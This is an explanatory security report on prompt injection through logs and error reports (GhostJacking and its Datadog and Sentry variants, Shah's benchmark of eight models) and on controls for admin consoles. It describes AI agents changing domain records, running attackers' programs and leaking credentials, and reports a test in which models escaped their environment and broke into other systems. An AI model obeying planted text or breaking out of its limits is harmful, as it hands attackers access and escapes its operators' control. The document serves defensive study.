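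An agent can also do damage by acting too readily against real machines and accounts. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, summarises a paper on response agents that could isolate machines, block domains and reset users' accounts. Given planted evidence, an agent running on GPT-5.2 took containment action in every test, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were also vulnerable. Nguyen's check might not stop these mistakes, because an agent can wrongly isolate a real server whose name comes from a trusted field.

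### GhostJacking: a blocked request that changed a domain

Tenet Security, an Israeli startup, presented an attack called GhostJacking at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas on 9 August 2026. The company used general coding agents instead of a SOC product, but gave them the typical security task of reviewing what a firewall had blocked.

The firewall belonged to Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and blocks hostile requests to them. Customers can also use Cloudflare to manage their domain records, the public entries that tell browsers and mail servers which machines to contact for a domain. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* and SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describe five steps in the attack.

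1. The attackers sent a request that they expected the firewall to block. Its user-agent string contained text that looked like a security scanner's report of a problem with the domain records.
2. Cloudflare blocked the request and logged it, including the text.
3. An analyst asked an AI agent to review the blocked requests.
4. The agent treated the text as a genuine finding and changed the domain records to fix the supposed problem. The new records could send the company's web traffic and email to the attackers.
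5. The agent reported that it had solved the problem.

The agent in the demonstration was Cursor, an AI code editor. It connected to Cloudflare through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to other software. One connection let it read the logs, and another let it change settings in the account. The attack required both permissions. An agent that could only read the logs might have given the analyst bad advice, but it could not have changed the records itself.

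Tenet also tried the attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Sonnet 4.6. It worked in 9 of 10 trials on a set-up that Cloudflare recommends, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. With only ten trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 61% by the same kind of calculation as above, though even that would be high enough for an attacker.

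### The Datadog and Sentry variants

The other two variants did not involve a firewall. Datadog, a monitoring service, gives its customers keys that let their websites report errors. The keys have to be visible in the websites' code, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of them. Anyone with a key can send Datadog a false error, and Tenet sent one that included an urgent "diagnostic" step. When an engineer asked Claude Code, again with Sonnet 4.6, to check for errors, the agent followed the step, ran the attackers' program and sent them cloud credentials.

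Sentry, which collects error reports from software, has a similar public key. Tenet used Sentry to show how one AI agent can mislead another. Sentry's own agent, Seer, read a false report and repeated the suggested fix as its own conclusion. Cursor then accepted the fix because it came from Seer, and ran the attackers' program. A check of only the text Cursor received would have turned up an analysis by Sentry's agent and no sign of an outsider.

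Tenet Security had already tested a simpler version of the attack on Sentry. Its *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) reports that more than 100 agents acted on errors Tenet had planted. The agents ran the program with the rights of the developers using them. One of the agents belonged to a company worth about $250 billion, according to TechSpective (2026). The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack worked 85% of the time in controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex.

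Tenet also told the agents in their standing instructions to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the program. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, told TechSpective that an agent treats the planted fix as the logical result of its own investigation, so it doesn't apply the warning about outside data. This explanation is plausible, but the interview includes no figures for the test. In Pandey and Bhujang's study, a similar warning combined with field labels reduced the success rate of imitated structure in summaries only from 96% to 75%.

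### How many organisations are exposed

Some of the figures for GhostJacking measure how widely companies use the three services, which is a poor guide to how many companies are vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine reported that half of Fortune 500 companies were vulnerable. That claim probably comes from usage figures in the same article, which reports that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. But a company that uses Cloudflare is vulnerable to the domain attack only if it also has an AI agent that can read the firewall's logs and change the domain records.

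Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies, or just over 1% of the Fortune 500. The real number is presumably higher, since an outsider cannot see every company's agents. The 2,388 organisations that Tenet counted as exposed through Sentry had a public key that anyone could use to send a false report, but this does not show that an AI agent would read the report, let alone run a program because of it.

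Tenet has a commercial interest in these findings. It launched publicly in June 2026, and *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) describes it as a company that protects organisations from their own agents. Its researchers told SC Media that "the real fix" is software that watches an agent and stops it before it acts, which is the kind of product Tenet sells. The demonstrations are still useful evidence that the attacks can work, but the success rates and exposure estimates deserve more caution because they come from Tenet alone.

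### The vendors' replies

Tenet informed Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare of the problem in June. Sentry called the underlying issue technically indefensible, according to TechSpective. *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (Callahan, 2026) reports that by 12 June Sentry had added a filter for one specific string but declined to make a more fundamental change. An attacker could probably get past such a filter by rewording the text.

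Sentry's position is easier to understand given that it has to accept error reports from browsers all over the world and can't know which of them an AI agent will read later or what that agent may do. Sternberg accepts this but thinks the vendors still share some responsibility. He compares the situation to the early years of cloud computing, when providers and customers had not yet agreed on who had to secure what.

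Only Tenet has reported how Cloudflare and Datadog replied. It said that the platforms acknowledged they could not fix the problem on their end, and that everything fixable had been fixed before the talk. Anthropic fixed a separate flaw that Tenet had found in Claude Desktop. That flaw let a malicious document send a user's data to an attacker.

### Why Sonnet 4.6 resisted one test and failed another

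Shah's April 2026 study is the broadest test of models that can act on logs. Shah planted commands in 32 cloud logs and error reports, prepared 10 harmless logs for comparison, and gave eight models tools for running commands. The test system intercepted every command, so none took effect. Each model saw each log five times, so each had 160 trials with planted commands.

The models were told that they could investigate and fix problems, but were given no specific order to make repairs. The results varied greatly.

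| Model | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
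| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The last column matters because a model can run dangerous commands without an attacker. Llama ran one on 44% of the harmless trials, in some cases perhaps because a log described repairs that someone had already finished. Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on poisoned ones, but more than half of those it ran on poisoned logs were the planted command itself. Sonnet 4.6 ran none on harmless logs, so its 19.4% rate on poisoned logs probably reflects the planted text, although it never ran a planted command as written.

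Tenet steered the same model, Sonnet 4.6, in 9 of 10 trials. The results may differ partly because the tests counted different things. Shah's strictest measure required the agent to run the exact planted command, while Tenet counted any trial in which the agent made the harmful change. This can't explain the whole difference, because Sonnet ran a dangerous command of any kind in only 31 of Shah's 160 trials.

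The wording probably mattered more. Shah wrote a fixed set of texts in advance and used them on every model. Tenet, according to SecurityWeek, had one AI agent develop an attack against another, using each refusal to help find wording that the target would accept. This was a laboratory test with two separate sessions, but a real attacker could do the same with a private copy of the agent before sending anything to a victim. A model that resists a fixed list of texts may therefore still fail against an attacker who can practise on it.

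An attacker can also send many requests. If each attempt independently had an 8.8% chance of success, the rate for Opus 4.6, at least one of ten would succeed about 60% of the time. But repeated attempts also increase the risk of detection, because Opus noticed the injection in 80% of the trials and Sonnet in 72%. A warning from the agent would help the security team if someone read it in time. A model could still act after noticing the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from one planted command and then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a setting on a production system.

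As in Pandey and Bhujang's study, text that resembled routine work was more effective than an obvious order. GPT-4o resisted one obvious command all five times but obeyed another all five times when the text cited a made-up company procedure. Devstral justified running a planted command by saying that "the resolution is documented in the logs".

Shah ran the 32 poisoned logs through filters designed to detect prompt injection. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one, Google's Model Armor flagged none, and an open-source filter from ProtectAI flagged one. Amazon's filter does not inspect tool output. The filters did flag the same texts when Shah presented them without the surrounding log, so the log's ordinary timestamps and error messages seem to have disguised them. Google told Shah that its reward programme did not cover ways to bypass such filters.

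Shah's simple instruction to investigate and report without carrying out any fixes was much more effective. Under it, Llama ran the planted command in 30% of trials, and every other model did so in fewer than 2%. Tenet's instruction to distrust tool output failed, perhaps because it asked the agent to judge each piece of text, whereas Shah's ruled out fixes altogether. But an agent told not to carry out fixes can no longer serve as a response agent.

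Shah's tools accepted any command, while a company's agent may have tools that allow far fewer. The tested models are also older than those available at the end of 2026. Newer models may resist these texts better, but they can also help attackers write more persuasive ones.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Public reports contain no confirmed case of a criminal or spy steering a security agent through a log. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported GhostJacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests. The closest thing to field evidence on log injection is Tenet's earlier test with Sentry, in which agents doing their normal work at real organisations ran an outside research team's program.

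Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers tried related methods on honeypots, decoy systems that the cloud security company had set up to attract them. The attackers sent prompts to AI agents that were open to the internet, apparently to make the agents run a command that would contact an outside server. Once that contact confirmed that an agent would run their commands, the attackers downloaded more. In successful attacks, they finally installed a program that mines cryptocurrency at the victim's expense.

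This is good evidence that criminals use prompt injection for profit. However, the intruders addressed the agents directly rather than hiding text in logs, and Wiz did not capture the prompts. It reconstructed their likely form from the programs that ran on the decoys.

Malware authors have also begun to target defenders' AI tools. *macOS.Gaslight*, by SentinelLABS, the research team of the EDR maker SentinelOne, analyses a Mac backdoor that appeared on a malware-sharing service in May 2026. The backdoor contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired sessions, full disks and failed operations. SentinelLABS thinks the messages are meant to make an AI tool stop analysing the file. It attributes the malware with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea.

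The messages imitate the format in which an AI analysis tool might receive its instructions. Pandey and Bhujang's study used much the same method when it imitated log structure, which spoiled 96% of the undefended summaries. However, SentinelLABS gives no evidence that the messages worked on anyone's tool. They were in a malware file that an analyst would submit for examination, and they were meant to stop the analysis, not to make an agent isolate a machine or change a firewall. SentinelLABS lists several earlier attempts to interfere with AI analysis, starting with a Windows program that Check Point documented in 2025, but each used only a single block of text.

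Google found many simple injections and few advanced ones on public web pages. Some injections were meant to make a visitor's AI assistant delete all the files on the visitor's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work and that most came from people experimenting or playing pranks. It concluded that attackers had not yet used the more sophisticated published methods on a large scale.

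Attackers may have had little reason so far to plant text in logs. A planted entry is useful only if an agent reads it and has rights worth misusing, and an outsider usually can't tell whether either is true. A stolen login to an EDR console is more reliable. This could change as more companies give their agents response authority, particularly if many use the same few products, because an attacker could then send the same text to thousands of companies.

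A successful attack might also look like a mistake by the agent. Endpoint security software treats the agent's actions as authorised, and the audit record would show a legitimate account changing a domain record or isolating a server. To identify the attack, an investigator would have to find out what the agent had read before it acted. The planted text should still be in the log unless the company has deleted it under its normal retention rules, but investigators will look there only if they suspect the log.

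## Which controls would have stopped these attacks

No single control would have stopped all of these attacks. For instance, requiring a second administrator's approval can delay a mass wipe from a stolen account, but it would have done nothing against REvil, which took over the Kaseya servers themselves. Many controls also slow defenders down in an emergency, and an intruder with enough rights can switch off some of these controls.

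The table rates eight controls against six cases. "Stop" means the control would probably have blocked a step the attackers needed, and "limit" means it would have slowed them or reduced the damage. "Unclear" means there is too little public information to judge. The Stryker ratings are based on an anonymous account of the wipe, which may be wrong. GhostJacking was a laboratory demonstration.

| Control | South Korea 2013 | Kaseya 2021 | Octo Tempest 2023 | BeyondTrust 2024 | Stryker 2026 | GhostJacking 2026 |
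|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Unclear | No | Limit | No | Unclear | No |
| Narrow roles and device groups | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | Stop |
| Rights that expire | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear | Limit | Limit |
| Treating consoles and automation accounts as Tier 0 | Limit | Stop | Limit | Stop | Unclear | Limit |
| Multi-admin approval | Unclear | No | Limit | No | Limit | Limit |
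| Caps on destructive actions | Unclear | No | Limit | No | Limit | No |
| Logs and alerts outside the tool | Unclear | Unclear | Limit | Limit | Limit | Limit |
| Separating reading from acting (AI agents only) | No | No | No | No | No | Stop |

Most entries in the South Korean column are "unclear" because the attackers exploited a flaw in the management server at Nonghyup but may have used stolen passwords elsewhere. A control that the server enforces works only against the use of stolen passwords. The table omits the Velociraptor intrusions because those intruders brought their own copy of the tool, and most of these controls protect tools that the victim already runs.

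### The advice after the Stryker attack

In its alert of 18 March 2026, CISA passed on three recommendations from Microsoft. An organisation should give each administrative role only the permissions its daily work needs, and limit which people and devices the role can affect. It should require phishing-resistant sign-in for privileged work. It should also require a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions, including device wipes and changes to applications, scripts and roles. CISA said the same principles apply to other endpoint management products.

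Microsoft and Stryker both contributed to the alert, which suggests that its advice is relevant to the attack. But CISA did not say which of these controls Stryker lacked. A day before the alert, *Best Practices* (2026) from Health-ISAC, a group that shares security warnings among health organisations, had recommended a second approver for every destructive Intune command.

Microsoft (2026) also recommended rights that expire, separate workstations for privileged work, and a documented emergency procedure with a review afterwards. Neither CISA's alert nor Microsoft's guidance includes a cap on how many devices an administrator can wipe in an hour.

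### Phishing-resistant sign-in

The best-known form of phishing-resistant sign-in is a security key that follows the FIDO2 standard. The key holds a secret that never leaves it, and it responds only to the website where the user registered it. A fake page that relays the victim's sign-in to the real site therefore gets nothing that the real site would accept.

Such keys are less useful against Octo Tempest, which often targets the process for replacing them. Microsoft has seen the group phone employees and persuade them to remove their FIDO2 keys. In the 2023 intrusion, the help desk removed an employee's second factor and the intruders registered their own. Microsoft advises accepting new registrations only from trusted locations and from devices that meet the company's requirements. This would have made the intruders' registration much harder, because they had not yet connected to the internal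 network. However, Microsoft has also seen the group use administrator rights to weaken this restriction by adding trusted locations and enrolling its own devices.

Stronger sign-in controls don't help if attackers can avoid signing in. REvil used a flaw to get past the login, and the intruders at BeyondTrust used an API key. A stolen session token also lets an attacker skip sign-in, because the real user has already completed it. Nobody has explained publicly how the Stryker intruders got their first administrator account, so it is impossible to tell whether a security key would have kept them out.

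*Hardening Intune* (Perez, 2026), a guide from the security company TrustedSec, suggests running the new sign-in rule for one or two weeks without enforcing it. The records then show which administrators have no key before the rule locks them out. Lost keys remain a problem, especially during an incident. Someone has to check the administrator's identity and issue a replacement, which gives an attacker another chance to get in by impersonating the administrator over the phone.

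### Narrow roles and device groups

Perez suggests dividing Intune work among several roles. Help desk staff can lock or restart a device but not wipe it, and app managers can neither wipe devices nor send scripts. Only a senior role allows destructive actions. Intune's scope tags can also restrict an administrator to certain devices, such as those in one region. If a company divided 80,000 devices equally among ten regions, an attacker who stole one regional administrator's account could wipe 8,000 of them.

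This would not have contained the reported attack on Stryker, because a Global Administrator's rights cover every region. Having fewer such accounts to steal would have helped. Perez recommends that nobody hold the Global Administrator role permanently for Intune work, which doesn't normally require it.

In October 2023, Microsoft advised companies using its security products to consider extra restrictions on live response and on changes to allow lists. An analyst could then investigate machines without being able to exempt a file from blocking. This advice addresses the step that let Octo Tempest run its ransomware, but it might not have stopped the group. Microsoft doesn't say what rights came with the EDR login the intruders found, and if the login belonged to whoever maintained the allow list, the intruders could still have added the file.

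Microsoft also advised against letting help desk staff make changes to Global Administrators' accounts. The employee whose account Octo Tempest took over was highly privileged. If that person was a Global Administrator, this restriction would have prevented the help desk from resetting the account, however convincing the caller was.

Device groups are hardest to maintain at night. An organisation with one analyst on duty has to either give that person access to every group or accept that nobody can isolate some machines until morning.

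### Rights that expire

With Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management, administrators activate a powerful role only when they need it, and it expires after a set period. Perez suggests a maximum of four hours for Intune roles and one hour for Global Administrator, with another person's approval required for Global Administrator. Microsoft doesn't let people approve their own activation, and a program's account can't approve anyone's.

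TrustedSec's *The Privileged Roles Nobody Talks About* points out that if a role is permanent, a stolen session token is privileged at all hours. An administrator who instead activates the role for four hours each working day holds it for 20 of the week's 168 hours, or about 12%.

The reported wipe at Stryker began at 1 a.m. at the company's headquarters. If the first account had needed approval to become a Global Administrator, a request at that hour might have aroused suspicion. But the intruders could have waited until the real administrator activated the role, and then needed only a few minutes to create another Global Administrator with permanent rights. Perez therefore recommends an alert whenever anyone assigns a role outside the normal activation process.

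Perez thinks it is reasonable to let Intune administrators activate their own role without approval. But a thief with an administrator's password and second factor could also activate the role and use it to order a wipe. Requiring approval for every activation would be safer but would slow the response to an incident. Companies also usually keep emergency accounts for when normal sign-in fails, and these need powerful rights that are available immediately.

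### Consoles and automation accounts as Tier 0

Treating Intune or an EDR console as Tier 0 means protecting it as carefully as a domain controller. Perez recommends that administrators reach Intune only from privileged access workstations, which are dedicated computers with no email and little or no web browsing. A company should have at least two of these workstations for each critical function and consider keeping a recovery workstation out of Intune, so that an intruder who wiped every managed device would not also erase the computers staff need to regain control. Perez also advises keeping emergency credentials in a safe rather than in a password manager on a managed device.

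Intune can also affect who is able to sign in. Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* explains that Intune reports whether a device meets the company's security rules, and Entra can refuse access to devices that don't. An intruder could change those rules so that healthy computers failed them, locking out the staff who needed to respond while the intruder wiped other devices.

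Tier 0 treatment would have been particularly effective in the Kaseya attack because it would have kept the VSA servers' login pages off the open internet. The agents on clients' computers also needed to reach the servers, so providers would have had to restrict those connections separately. In South Korea, the same approach would have made it harder for the attackers to get from an infected office PC to the update server, although they could have looked for an administrator's computer instead.

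In the 2024 theft, only BeyondTrust could have applied this control, by protecting the system that held the key as carefully as the service it provided to customers.

For automation accounts, Perez recommends listing every program that has rights in Intune, deleting any that nobody can justify, and replacing the remaining secrets every 90 days. Replacing secrets regularly makes old, forgotten ones useless, but it protects little against an attacker who acts quickly. A secret stolen at a random point in a 90-day cycle would work for another 45 days on average, and the attacker in the Drift case used the stolen tokens over about ten days.

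The main cost is inconvenience. An administrator who gets an alert at home has to reach a dedicated workstation before doing anything about it.

### What multi-admin approval covers

When an administrator requests an action that Intune's approval rules protect, Intune holds the request and requires a written reason. A different administrator, from a designated group, then approves or rejects the request. If it is approved, the first administrator must return and click "Complete" before Intune carries out the action.

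Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* lists what an organisation can protect:

- wiping, retiring and deleting devices
- app deployments, but not app protection policies
- scripts for Windows devices
- compliance and configuration policies
- administrators' roles
- device categories
- the approval rules themselves.

Each kind of action needs its own approval rule. Reinhard (2026), in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune*, recommends covering all of them, because an intruder who can't wipe devices may try to send them a malicious script instead. These actions don't include live response or changes to allow lists in an EDR console. In the Octo Tempest case, approval in the device management system could have delayed the distribution of the ransomware, but it would not have prevented the change in the EDR.

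Microsoft had already extended approval to wipes before the Stryker attack. No public source says whether Stryker used it.

### Who can switch it off

According to Microsoft, Intune Administrators and anyone with a custom role that includes the necessary permissions can manage the approval rules. An administrator can't approve their own request, and even a Global Administrator's changes need approval from someone else. Changes to the rules are also protected actions, so one account should not be able to remove a rule alone.

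Microsoft is less clear about this elsewhere in the manual. An organisation that turns on approval for role changes too early can lock itself out of the settings that approval depends on. Microsoft tells it to delete the rule for roles and doesn't mention a second administrator in the instructions. Microsoft answers a question about turning approval off by saying only that administrators with the appropriate permissions can manage the rules.

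A Global Administrator may be able to get around the approval rule without deleting anything. Reinhard explains that they can create a second administrator account, add it to the approver group and use it to approve the first account's requests. The rule checks that the two accounts are different, but it can't check whether the same person controls both.

This is a serious weakness in the Stryker case, where the intruders reportedly controlled both the account they had taken over and the Global Administrator account they had created. Reinhard writes that approval would have stopped the attack "dead in its tracks", but later in the same article says that it gives no protection against a compromised Global Administrator. If the anonymous report is right, the later statement applies. Approval would still have forced the intruders to take several more steps, including changing the approvers'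 group, and each step would have been another chance to detect them.

Until June 2026, a program that signed in with its own credentials could bypass approval. Reinhard (2026) reports in *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls* that Microsoft then applied its approval rules to programs too. A program can't approve a request, so unattended automation stops until a person responds. A company can exempt a program if a second administrator agrees, but anyone who steals an exempt program's credentials can skip approval.

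### Delay and tired reviewers

Intune doesn't notify approvers of new requests, and Microsoft advises administrators to contact them directly about urgent ones. A request expires if no one acts on it for three days. If a laptop with sensitive files goes missing at midnight, the administrator may have to wake a colleague before wiping it. Isolating an infected machine through an EDR console doesn't require approval in Intune, but sending a clean-up script to a thousand machines through Intune may.

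Microsoft recommends an emergency procedure for such cases, with a review afterwards. An intruder could use the same procedure, so the security team should receive an alert as soon as anyone uses it.

Approval requirements are also weaker when approvers are tired. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) lists "oversight fatigue" among the risks of using AI in security work, and requests from people can cause it just as easily. A company can reduce this fatigue by requiring approval for fewer actions, but an intruder can then do more without approval.

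Microsoft offers an AI agent that assesses Intune approval requests for the administrator. It compares them with similar past requests and with information about threats and risky accounts. This could help a busy approver notice an unusual request. But the requester writes the reason for the request, so an intruder could use it to try to mislead the agent.

### A cap on the number of wipes

The intruders reportedly wiped 80,000 devices in three hours, or about 444 a minute. If Stryker's management service had required a second person's approval for more than 50 wipes an hour, they would have reached the first hour's limit in about seven seconds. Without that approval, they could have wiped only 150 devices in three hours, less than 0.2% of the reported total. Wiping all 80,000 would have taken nearly 67 days.

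A limit of 50 an hour still allows 1,200 wipes a day, which should be enough for lost phones and departing employees. Administrators would need approval for unusual jobs, such as closing a large office. But an intruder could choose which 150 devices to wipe, and might start with the security team's.

Some device management products already limit bulk actions. Omnissa's *Wipe Protection* (2026) describes a setting in Workspace ONE UEM, a competitor of Intune, that counts wipes and deletions over a chosen period. In Omnissa's example, once more than 10 devices are wiped within 20 minutes, the system holds further wipes until an administrator reviews them, and it can alert administrators by email. With that setting, the attack described at Stryker would have paused after about ten devices. SOTI's *The Stryker Microsoft Intune Attack* describes limits on bulk actions in SOTI's product, which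 customers can set for a role, a group or a single user.

How much protection the pause gives depends on who can end it. Omnissa lets an administrator with top-level access to the organisation release the held wipes, and its instructions don't require a second person to do this. *How the "Stryker" Intune Wipe Incident Highlights a Critical Gap*, published by the technology reseller WWT, argues that Omnissa's controls could have greatly reduced the damage, but acknowledges that an intruder might turn off the protection. It recommends an immediate alert if anyone does. Requiring a second person to raise the limit would be stronger, but an intruder who controls two accounts could get around it, as with multi-admin approval.

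A cap on destructive actions would not have helped against REvil, because the gang controlled the server that would have enforced it. It also would not have stopped the intruders at the Treasury, who were reading documents. It could have limited Octo Tempest's ransomware if it had also covered software deployments. Petri recommends sending risky changes to a small pilot group, then expanding in stages. This would slow an intruder only if the system enforced the stages.

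The same hourly limit doesn't suit every action. If ransomware had infected 500 machines, defenders limited to 50 isolations an hour would need ten hours to isolate them all. A company could set a low limit for wipes and a much higher one for isolation.

### Logs and alerts outside the tool

An intruder who controls a console may be able to clear its alerts, so the security team needs a copy of the records in a system that the console's administrators can't change. The team also needs a way to receive alerts that doesn't depend on the affected accounts. Email alone isn't enough, because Octo Tempest used mailbox rules to delete vendors' warnings.

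Petri recommends monitoring Intune and Entra events together, which would make a pattern like the one reported at Stryker easier to notice. Perez suggests a separate alert for changes that a program makes in Intune, because a company may otherwise watch only its human administrators. For EDR products, Microsoft advises checking recent additions to allow lists and any new scripts that remove machines from the EDR's control.

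In the Octo Tempest case, the EDR raised alerts, but the customer didn't resolve them. A second copy of the alerts would have helped only if someone had been responsible for acting on it. At the Treasury, the intruders worked outside office hours, so an alert about remote-support sessions at night might have exposed them earlier.

Alerts work best with a cap on device wipes, which gives the security team time to act. With a limit of 50 wipes an hour, Stryker would have lost at most 50 devices during a ten-minute delay in responding, instead of more than 4,000. The team still needs someone awake to receive the alerts, and every new alert rule adds false alarms for that person to check.

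### Official limits on AI agents' rights

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), agencies from five countries advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

The agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write anywhere in a computer's file system. An insider asks it to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. An agent that could write only where updates required could not have deleted them. The agencies also warn against checking an agent's permissions only when it starts, because an attacker can exploit an approval that is no longer appropriate.

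Security teams may find it hard to apply the low-risk rule, since isolating a server is seldom low-risk. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on cyber defence is more open to automation. It says AI may help run several response playbooks in parallel at machine speed if people oversee high-impact decisions. But it also recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating even one laptop changes its state, so a strict reading would require approval every time and remove much of the speed advantage. An organisation that wants automatic isolation has to decide in advance which machines an agent can isolate without approval.

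In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that organisations should be able to interrupt an agent and reverse its actions. The advice followed a test by OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model left their test environment. The models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in other software, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. The test shows that a capable agent can sometimes gain access that nobody gave it, so limiting an agent's permissions isn't a complete defence.

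### Separating the agent that reads from the program that acts

An organisation can also keep text written by outsiders away from the part of the system that can respond to incidents. One AI model reads the logs but can't change anything. It fills in a fixed form with a type of incident, a machine and an action from a short list. An ordinary program checks the form and carries out the action without receiving the log's text.

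Using separate agents to read the firewall's logs and change its settings would have stopped the domain change in the GhostJacking demonstration, where one agent could do both. Letting the agent change settings only briefly, after an analyst had asked for a specific change, would also have reduced the risk.

Using two agents isn't enough if they exchange ordinary text, because the first can pass on the attackers' instruction, as Sentry's agent did in Tenet's demonstration. The form they exchange must therefore not allow free text, and the machine's name or address should come from a trusted field, as in Nguyen's defence.

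Planted text can still affect what the reading model puts in the form, as Pandey and Bhujang's test of fixed answers showed. The model might also choose a real server and a permitted action for the wrong reason. A human reviewer can catch such a mistake by reading the original log, but not by reading only the misled model's summary.

The form also has the same drawback as limiting an agent to existing playbooks, because an unfamiliar attack may need a response that isn't on the list.
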